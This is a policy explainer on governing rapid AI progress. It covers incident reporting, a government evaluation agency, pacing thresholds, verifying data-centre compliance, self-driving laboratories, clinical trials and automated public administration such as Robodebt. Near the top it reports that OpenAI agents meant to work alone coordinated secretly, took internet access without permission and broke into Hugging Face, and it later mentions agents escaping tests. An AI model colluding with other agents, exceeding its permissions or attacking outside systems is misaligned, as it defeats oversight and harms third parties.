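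Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show the weakness of relying on goodwill. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but it doesn't apply to a confidential report to a government that can keep secrets.

A voluntary system can also miss dangerous events. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were each supposed to complete security tests alone. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, although both laws cover models that companies use only internally.

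### An agency that can check the reports

Reports are useful only if officials understand them, which in the United States would be the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, with a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, pay outside evaluators and write plans for a sudden jump in AI capability.

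Even $84 million may not be enough. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. If 184 officials each used that much on 250 working days, the bill would be about $110 million. An agency that wants to keep up with the companies therefore needs a larger budget or cheap access to their models, but cheap access would make it dependent on the companies it is supposed to oversee.

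AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to their work. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can demand narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November. A White House accord that thezvi, in *AI #188*, describes as "morally binding" also called for such evaluators. These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and a government can't assume that they would continue in a crisis.

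Most countries have no leading AI company to inspect. They can still train a small team to run independent tests, share results with other countries' AI institutes, and require companies to provide information as a condition of selling AI in their market. Any government can test its agency with an exercise in which officials receive a company's figures showing that its rate of progress has tripled, and have a week to verify them and advise a minister. The agency isn't ready if officials spend that week working out whom to contact.

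### What the law covers so far

American bills would fill some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers.

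By early December Congress had passed none of these. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, also describes the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would put government evaluators inside companies. Requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a company from using a model for its own research. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as the tenfold speed-up takes in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

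The European Union already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. It is less clear whether these powers apply inside a laboratory. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could soon clarify this.

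### Thresholds that move compute

IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague to guide a government, so it proposes a more specific version. The government and companies first agree which kinds of automated research would be too risky, and at what level. If a company crosses that threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, or making AI and society safer. For example, if OpenAI had moved a third of its research and training compute to serving customers in December 2025, it would have freed roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 29,000 AI workers at ten chips each.

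The hard part is choosing what to measure. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity could also push companies to improve models in ways perplexity doesn't capture. Tests of specific dangers, such as hacking ability, are harder to evade but take longer to run. A government could use a simple measure to decide when to look more closely, then run specific tests to decide what to do.

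Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In November he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

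If a company trains a model for three months and then waits two or three more, it completes two to two and a half rounds a year instead of four. Using the older model to start work on the next one would recover some of that time. The wait would give evaluators a fixed period to find problems, which is useful even if nobody agrees on r.

### Checking compliance

A company or country that slows down wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. Courts and inspectors can enforce a rule within one country, but IFP thinks that governments checking on each other would now have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down, because better tools aren't ready. Perhaps 50 people in the world work on those tools.

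Several methods of checking how a data centre's chips are used are in development. Meters can record the data centre's power use, which gives clues about the kind of work its chips are doing. Inspectors can rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Confirming that chips are serving customers would probably be easiest. Telling safety research from research that makes models stronger would be much harder, since both can involve the same kinds of experiment.

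IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to build test equipment, which could cost tens of millions of dollars, and then a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. None of this helps if a country hides a data centre, so intelligence agencies would have to use satellites and chip sales records to look for undeclared ones.

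### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He is concerned that large companies shape rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That concern is reasonable for paperwork and compulsory testing, but a waiting period before using a much stronger model would mostly restrict the companies that have one. Chan and colleagues point to a different danger, that a government could use its powers to slow every company except a favourite. Lawmakers can reduce both risks by applying the rules only to companies above a published capability threshold and by letting courts review decisions.

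Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump also opposed the September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. A common objection is that the United States would lose its lead over China. IFP puts Chinese models about eight months behind. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the gap would close in about 16 months. Chinese progress might slow too, since some of it comes from training on the outputs of American models. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines to protect the lead, and it also wants talks with China on shared guidelines. A long slowdown would be hard to sustain without China's agreement, but a two-month wait before a risky step would cut the lead by only a quarter.

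Slowing AI research could also delay new medicines and other benefits. IFP answers that moving chips from research to customers would spread the benefits of existing models sooner, and that a government that waits for a disaster may choose a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. A limit could also let research speed up from today's pace. If research could go ten times as fast as it does now, a rule that held it to three times would still allow three years of progress in one.

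## Building laboratories that can test what AI proposes

Developing new medicines and materials requires laboratory tests as well as better AI models, and the tests are usually slower. In mathematics, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. If a step fails, the system can try again within minutes. In chemistry or biology, someone has to make the substance and measure what it does, and cells take days to grow.

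IFP argues that AI speeds up a field most where researchers can put its knowledge into a form that models can read, check answers quickly and use the results soon. Where checking is slow, untested ideas pile up. In 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude design proteins in runs of 24 to 48 hours, each of which produced 30 designs for one target. A hundred copies of Claude, each taking 48 hours per run, would produce 1,500 designs a day. A laboratory that could test 500 a day would have 30,000 waiting after a month.

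### What testing still settles

In November 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked the company's GPT-6.2 model to design proteins that would attach to five targets, including proteins associated with cancer and immune diseases. The GPT-6 models can design protein shapes using only reasoning and code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences (the order of each protein's chemical building blocks) and choose which designs to test. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in Nature.

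The computer had already screened these designs, so only laboratory tests could tell the successful 11% from the rest. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a team has to test 26 to be 95% sure of finding at least one that binds. At a 1% chance, it would have to test 299. Better AI can therefore reduce the number of tests needed by proposing fewer failures. But binding is an early requirement. A medicine also has to reach the right part of the body, spare healthy cells and survive manufacture and storage.

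In Anthropic's test of Claude's protein designs, two independent contract laboratories made every design exactly as Claude delivered it and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear measurements. Adaptyv, a company that tested the designs, didn't know which version of Claude had produced which protein, so its staff couldn't favour one. But the targets came from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions and benchmarks, and published results on them may have helped Claude. Some scientists have raised the same doubt about OpenAI's work.

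### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, in a loop. Suppose a researcher wants a battery electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge inside the cell) that conducts well, and can vary the amounts of four ingredients. The laboratory then repeats five steps:

1. Choose: software predicts the conductivity of each possible mixture and how uncertain each prediction is. It picks mixtures that look promising or that would reduce the uncertainty most. Most laboratories use a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation for this.
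2. Prepare: a robot measures out the ingredients and mixes them.
3. Run: the machine heats, stirs or filters the mixture for a set time.
4. Measure: an instrument records a signal, and software turns it into a number, here the conductivity.
5. Update: the software adds the number to its data, revises its predictions and chooses again.

Laboratories differ in how much of the loop people still do.

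| Degree of autonomy | What people do |
|---|---|
| Separate automated steps | Choose the experiments, or carry data between the software and the robots |
| Partly closed loop | Carry out some steps, such as loading samples or cleaning |
| Closed loop | Set the goal, supply materials and repair faults |
| Self-directed | Supervise a system that also sets its own research goals |

An experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks came close to a closed loop. GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. According to Scientific American, the experiment tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day.

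People still had to handle reagents (the chemicals used in each test) and improve the procedures. The results came from a single easily measured protein. When the team tried twelve others, a common detection method found only six of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. A manufacturer would need to repeat the search with its own protein before spending money on a cheaper recipe.

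### How much time the loop saves

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured the gains from letting software choose the experiments. They used two measures. The acceleration factor is

AF = n_ref ÷ n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the software needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number that a reference method needs. The enhancement factor is the software's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments.

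The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. Most studies compared the software with picking experiments at random. Random picking needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of mixtures, so a factor of 6 would cut that to about 12.

Scientists don't pick experiments at random, though, and the gains over human experts are smaller. In one simple search for the best temperature, experts took 13 or 14 trials and the software took 10, a factor of 1.3. In a harder test, 50 expert chemists competed with software on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration tends to rise with the number of variables, so self-driving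 laboratories are most useful for problems too complicated for a person to picture.

The enhancement factor peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. For the electrolyte with four ingredients, that means 40 to 80 experiments. After that, random search gradually catches up because it has covered more of the possibilities. A laboratory with a long queue might therefore move on to the next problem around then, unless the researcher needs the very best mixture.

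Robots also do more experiments in the same time. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state can run 5 to 10 times as many experiments with Big Kahuna, a battery-materials robot, as they can by hand, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). If an expert would also need 1.3 times as many experiments as the software, the total speedup is 6.5 to 13 times.

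Setting up the robot reduces that gain. A scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into steps that Big Kahuna can perform. If a set of experiments takes 20 weeks by hand and 2 weeks on the robot, but the set-up takes 3 weeks, the whole job is only 4 times as fast. Cutting the set-up to a day would make it more than 9 times as fast. PNNL built an AI system, AutoLabs, to write those steps, and it succeeded on all five test experiments, which ranged from simple mixing to multi-stage reactions.

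### The A-Lab dispute

A fast laboratory can also produce wrong results faster. In 2023 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in Nature that in 17 days its A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays shows how a crystal's atoms are arranged.

In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product and found that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own position, but the two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns. The chemists blamed unreliable automatic analysis and predictions that ignored this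 kind of disorder.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but argued that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots mixed and heated the powders as intended. The failure came at the measuring step, which matters because other researchers may train models on a laboratory's results. A laboratory can have an expert check five randomly chosen identifications every week. If two-thirds of the A-Lab's identifications were wrong, one such check would have had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one error.

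### Five things to build

A self-driving laboratory needs robots, which are the simplest part to buy, and instruments that software can control. Many instruments work only with their maker's own program. A laboratory can avoid this problem by requiring open, documented interfaces in its purchase contracts, since adding them later may depend on the manufacturer. The contract can define the purchase as complete when a program written by another laboratory can run the instrument.

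A laboratory should settle on shared data formats before its first experiment. Each record needs the sample's origin, the settings, the units, the raw signal and the version of the software that interpreted it. The laboratory should record failed experiments too, because a model trained only on successes has no examples of mixtures that don't work. Older data take more effort. IFP notes that many scientific datasets sit on hard drives in government agencies and universities. Darío Gil, the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science, told FedScoop that making data ready for AI is different from putting them up for download (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

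Running out of samples or reagents can stop a laboratory's work. At Ginkgo's average pace, a day without one essential chemical would prevent 600 tests. A new batch of the same chemical may also behave differently, and the software could wrongly classify the change as a discovery. Technicians can catch this by testing a standard sample with every new batch.

An automated laboratory needs technicians who understand both the robots and the science. In October 2026 the Department of Energy opened a fellowship pilot for about 100 PhD students, who will each work in a national laboratory and at a company. The pilot could cost up to $100 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). The doctorates take four years, so students who start in 2027 will finish in 2031. Shorter courses for technicians already working in laboratories would help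 sooner.

Finally, outside teams need access to these laboratories. Adaptyv already sells testing to customers, who send designs and receive measurements. A public laboratory could do the same for universities and small companies, but these users also need quick funding. American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, according to IFP, whereas GPT-5's search at Ginkgo took about two months. Small vouchers for laboratory time would avoid most of that wait. A laboratory that makes DNA for outside customers must also check who they are and screen the sequences, because someone could order parts of a dangerous virus.

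### The Genesis Mission

The United States is trying to build much of this at once. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The country spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, and Gil wants to double the productivity and impact of that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That requires growth of about 7% a year.

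The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, fewer than 6% of them. On 8 October 2026 it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Some projects build laboratories directly. Berkeley Lab, home of the A-Lab, leads one on AI systems that work with autonomous laboratories to find new materials. The smaller first-phase projects must also evaluate whether AI makes discovery faster, which will give the government some evidence before it spends more.

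On the same day, the Department of Energy chose four national laboratories to build test sites for laboratory robots (*DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, 2026). Argonne will study whether robots improve with use. Brookhaven will collect verified failures and check both that the robot completed its movement and that the experiment gave a valid scientific result. A-Lab lacked the second check. Oak Ridge will connect robots and instruments through standard interfaces, so that other laboratories don't have to rebuild the software. SLAC will work on X-ray and electron facilities, where some decisions take microseconds.

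These are sensible tasks, but their funding is small and uncertain. The four projects have $30 million in planned funding, of which only $2 million comes from the 2026 budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds*. Companies have promised Genesis more than 80 times the planned amount, about $2.5 billion, in computing, access to models and similar help. Other Genesis projects also pay for experiments, so the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, but the mission could still end up with far more ideas than it can test.

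The remaining $28 million depends on Congress. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work. Congress had not passed it by 5 December, and the government was running on a stopgap at 2026 spending levels that expires on 11 December. Negotiators were working on another stopgap that would last into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*, and a congressman also expected it to run into March in Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. In that case, the robot projects might not learn their 2027 budget until almost six months after their selection.

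Genesis may also be competing with other research for money. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The concern is reasonable, because an AI project would gain little from money taken from the facilities that run its experiments.

Canada moved earlier and had invested more than $500 million of public and private money in self-driving laboratories by August 2025, according to IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025). IFP proposed that the US Department of Energy spend $80 million on self-driving laboratories at its national laboratories, almost three times what the robot test sites may eventually receive. Much of Canada's public money came as a single seven-year grant of about C$200 million to the University of Toronto in 2023. A grant of that length lets a laboratory hire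 engineers and order instruments without waiting for each year's budget. It also commits the government to equipment that could become outdated, so it makes sense to keep part of the money for replacements.

### Tests that robots can't hurry

Some tests are slow because they measure something that takes time, but researchers can occasionally predict the result instead of waiting for it. In 2020 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for fast-charging methods that didn't wear batteries out. Software predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, which let the team screen 224 methods in 16 days instead of more than 500. The team then ran some of the batteries to the end of their lives to check the predictions.

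Clinical trials, which test medicines on people, are the hardest case. In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, published these averages for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | What it establishes | Average time | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in fewer than 100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
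| Phase 3 | Benefit and side effects, often in thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Approval | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages take 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If finding a drug takes another five years, an AI system that found one instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by predicting more accurately which drugs will work. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, each approved drug would need about 6 candidates in trials instead of 13, and hospitals could test twice as many promising candidates with the same staff.

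Governments can also shorten trials, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed according to IFP. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before the trial results came in, so a failure would have wasted money without endangering patients. Companies overlapped trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Scientists had already studied related viruses and the mRNA method for years, which also helped.

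The pandemic shortened the trials too, because a vaccine trial can end only when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the groups. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and counted 170 cases, 162 of them among those who received a placebo. For a disease a tenth as common, they would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. A government therefore shouldn't expect an ordinary medicine to take only nine months.

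Britain's RECOVERY trial is a better model for everyday use, because most of its speed came from simpler organisation. Its researchers enrolled their first COVID-19 patient nine days after drafting the plan. Doctors in 176 hospitals filled in short forms, and the researchers took much of the other data from national health records. Three months later they showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial randomly assigned thousands of patients to treatments, so its speed didn't weaken the evidence. It was also fast because it measured deaths within 28 days, and few diseases allow a result that soon.

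A health ministry can prepare the same way in ordinary times by setting up standing contracts between hospitals, one ethics review for all sites, linked records and a trial plan that lets doctors add new drugs. It can then test the network by measuring how long a harmless trial takes to enrol its first patient. Regulators can review each part of an application as companies finish it, although even an instant decision would save only 1.3 of the 10.5 years.

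Other parts of a trial need people and time. By a standard statistical rule, if 3,000 participants take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A drug taken by ten million people could harm 10,000 of them. Early signs of benefit can also mislead, since some cancer drugs shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. A regulator that approves a medicine on early signs should therefore require the company to keep following patients, and should withdraw the medicine if the benefit doesn't appear.

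## Automating public administration

Faster public administration would speed up many inventions more than new medicines, whose trials take so long that a quicker decision from the regulator would save little time. A company with a new battery, for example, may need permits, an inspection and a grant, and its first big customer may be a ministry that takes a year to award a contract. If AI puts people out of work, they will also need unemployment benefits on time.

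A fast takeoff would create many more of these cases and leave less time to handle them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years. At that pace, a safety rule that took three years to write would be as outdated when it took effect as a thirty-year-old rule is today. The paper recommends that governments start now on removing the rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

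Some offices are already struggling with AI-written paperwork. Researchers found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed the public's use of AI for a surge in requests, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. In Manchester, an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application, the journalist Dan Peters reports. At ten minutes each, one officer would need seven working weeks to read them.

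Automated administration means using AI systems to handle or decide government casework. An office has to prepare its records, choose which decisions software may make, get legal authority for them, and test the software before using it widely. It also has to expand its capacity to handle appeals and hire people who understand the system.

### Putting records and rules in order

Estonia began building its digital state around 2001. Residents have a digital identity, and a system called X-Road lets government databases exchange information, so offices generally don't ask people for facts the state already holds. Since 2019, parents haven't had to apply for most family benefits. When they register a birth, software checks what they are entitled to and sends them an offer.

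Automating decisions works only if the registers are accurate. If decisions depend on five registers and each is right 98% of the time, about a tenth of them will rest on at least one wrong fact, however good the AI is. An office can check a register by drawing 500 records at random and asking the people concerned whether they are correct. One office should also be responsible for each fact, and people should be able to see and correct their own records.

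Automating public administration also requires attention to the rules themselves. In 2025 Seattle tested CivCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in building permit applications before people submit them. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* notes that staff sometimes found it hard to define which projects needed which documents. In four cases the tool asked for a land survey that staff had decided to waive. One of those projects was entirely inside an existing basement, so the steep slope outside didn't matter. A city can write that exception into its rules, but it can't foresee every exception, so applicants need a way to reach a person who can grant one.

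### Choosing which decisions software may make

Officials can sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the office could undo it.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a permit when nothing has changed | The office corrects it at little cost | Software |
| Paying a benefit to someone whose records show they qualify | The state loses some money | Software, with spot checks |
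| Refusing a permit for a house extension | The owner loses months | An official, using a draft from the software |
| Stopping a benefit or demanding repayment | Someone may lose their home | An official who has heard from the person |
| Approving a chemical plant or taking a child into care | Nobody can fully undo the harm | Officials, with AI finding information |

A useful rule for simple cases is to let software approve applications but not refuse them. Applicants who clearly qualify get an immediate answer, and officials spend their time on the rest. The state will pay some people who don't qualify, so it needs spot checks and a limit on how much the software can pay out.

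Software also needs legal authority to make decisions. Many laws give a decision to a particular official, and a court may cancel decisions that no official made. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a specific law permits them and the office has no discretion. EU data protection law restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having an official approve whatever the software recommends may therefore not satisfy the law.

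### Robodebt

Australia ran an automated debt recovery scheme, Robodebt, without proper legal authority for more than three years. The government launched it nationally in 2016 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the benefits agency with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or bank statements, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

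Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that they had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation is right only for people whose income never changes, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need unemployment benefits.

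Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. Under Robodebt the agency could send out that many notices in a week, because it no longer had staff check each one. People who got the notices had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

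The scheme lasted because the people who knew it was unlawful couldn't stop it. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme began, and that ministers' proposal to cabinet left those doubts out. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The agency kept using the method and didn't file an appeal, which might have led to a binding ruling. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem never heard of them. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

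Robodebt's software did a division that anyone could have checked. It did not require AI, and better technology would have issued the same wrong debts.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the amount later. For years, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent couldn't document part of the costs. A parent who had received €8,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €500 might have to repay all €8,000. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents they had labelled fraudulent or grossly negligent.

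From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check. The model gave each application a score, and not having Dutch nationality raised it. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair explains that the official who received a high-scoring case wasn't told why the score was high. The official therefore had no way to judge whether the software was right. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

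The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the basic payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The courts didn't correct the error for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Parents who appealed often lacked the documents the authority held about them. In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate a group of parents, but managers set her memo aside. Politicians had demanded tougher action after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, so officials had more reason to fear missing a fraudster than accusing an innocent parent.

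Both governments could have found the problem earlier by publishing how many decisions officials or judges overturned, and why. When a tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the office should have to either appeal within a fixed time or recalculate every case decided under that rule.

### Testing against a comparison group

A test needs a comparison group of similar cases that officials handle in the usual way at the same time. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial in Colorado's unemployment office. Their AI tool drafted the questions that officials send to workers and employers when the two disagree about why a job ended. Eight officials alternated between weeks with and without the tool and wrote 788 sets of questions. Reviewers compared the sets without knowing which were written with AI.

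In a Colorado trial, an AI tool for drafting questions saved officials an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, and made no clear difference to quality. All eight officials still called it useful. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to the ones the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial, by 56% to 26%. Those officials may have done better because they had no backlog and knew that someone was watching. Without the second comparison, Colorado might have bought the tool. The AI was a small model that could run inside the state's own secure system, so a 2026 model might do better.

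Surveys of users can mislead in the same way. More than 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the departments involved, examined its own pilot more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It found that 72% of users who responded were satisfied, but it found no evidence that the time they saved had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. The department also counted time that users might have overlooked, which they spent on tasks they did only because they had Copilot.

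Some tools seem to save time on a single step. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials with and without AI tools. Those given summaries of interview transcripts spent 23 minutes less on review, a saving of about a third, and an AI search tool saved 37 minutes a case on country research. Sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without the tools. The trials were small, and officials logged their own times. Specialists also checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In normal use, either someone keeps doing those checks, which takes up part of the time saved, or officials receive the faulty summaries.

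Software that replaces a manager's judgement can make an office slower. In a study of 1,405 cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, an algorithm assigned cases to some legal analysts while managers assigned cases to the rest (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). About 40% of cases finished on time under managers, and the algorithm lowered that share by 5 percentage points. Managers knew which analysts could handle difficult cases, but the algorithm's data didn't include that. A simpler feature that only suggested a completion date for each case raised the on-time share by about 4 points, mainly where managers still assigned the work.

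Advice to officials has also worked in child protection. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where some supervisors' case files included a risk score. Supervisors who had the score directed more services and foster care to the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of mistreatment. They found no sign that the score widened racial disparities. The Dutch authority, by contrast, used its risk score to choose whom to suspect and included nationality as a factor.

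### What AI could do for permit times

Seattle's trial is the most detailed evidence on permits here, though it estimates the time AI could save rather than measuring the time saved in use. City staff had given 90 reasons for rejecting 29 past applications as incomplete. CivCheck was set up to look for 55 of them and found 48, which is 87% of those 55 and just over half of all 90.

| Stage | Median without CivCheck | With the trial's checks | With broader checks |
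|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Checking that the design follows the rules | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

Adding the medians gives a rough total of 216 days without the tool, 175 with the checks in the trial and 125 with the broader checks. The estimates assume that applicants correct every mistake the tool finds. Even then, the second stage takes almost four months, because about six teams review each design in parallel and the stage can't end until the slowest one finishes. The city recommended starting with a live trial of the completeness check.

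The next stage can also start with neighbours' objections instead of with officials. English councils have tried an AI tool that sorts public responses to their local development plans. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the tool worked best with well-structured data and professional oversight. It would help a council sort thousands of AI-written objections, but the council would still have to decide whether repeated arguments deserved more weight.

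### More cases, more appeals

An office that decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong makes 500 errors. If AI helps it decide 100,000 applications a year and get only 2% wrong, each applicant is much less likely to get a wrong decision, but the office makes 2,000 errors. To keep errors at 500, it would need an error rate of 0.5%.

Some people also appeal against correct decisions. Suppose everyone with a wrong decision appeals, 3% of the others do, and one officer can hear 250 appeals a year.

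| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 285 | 2,940 |
| Total appeals | 785 | 4,940 |
| Appeals officers needed | About 3 | About 20 |

If the office kept its three appeals officers, the backlog would grow by about 4,200 cases in the first year, which would take them more than five years to clear. In practice, many people who receive wrong decisions never appeal, often because they are ill, don't understand the letter or assume the office is right. Appeals can therefore fall while errors rise.

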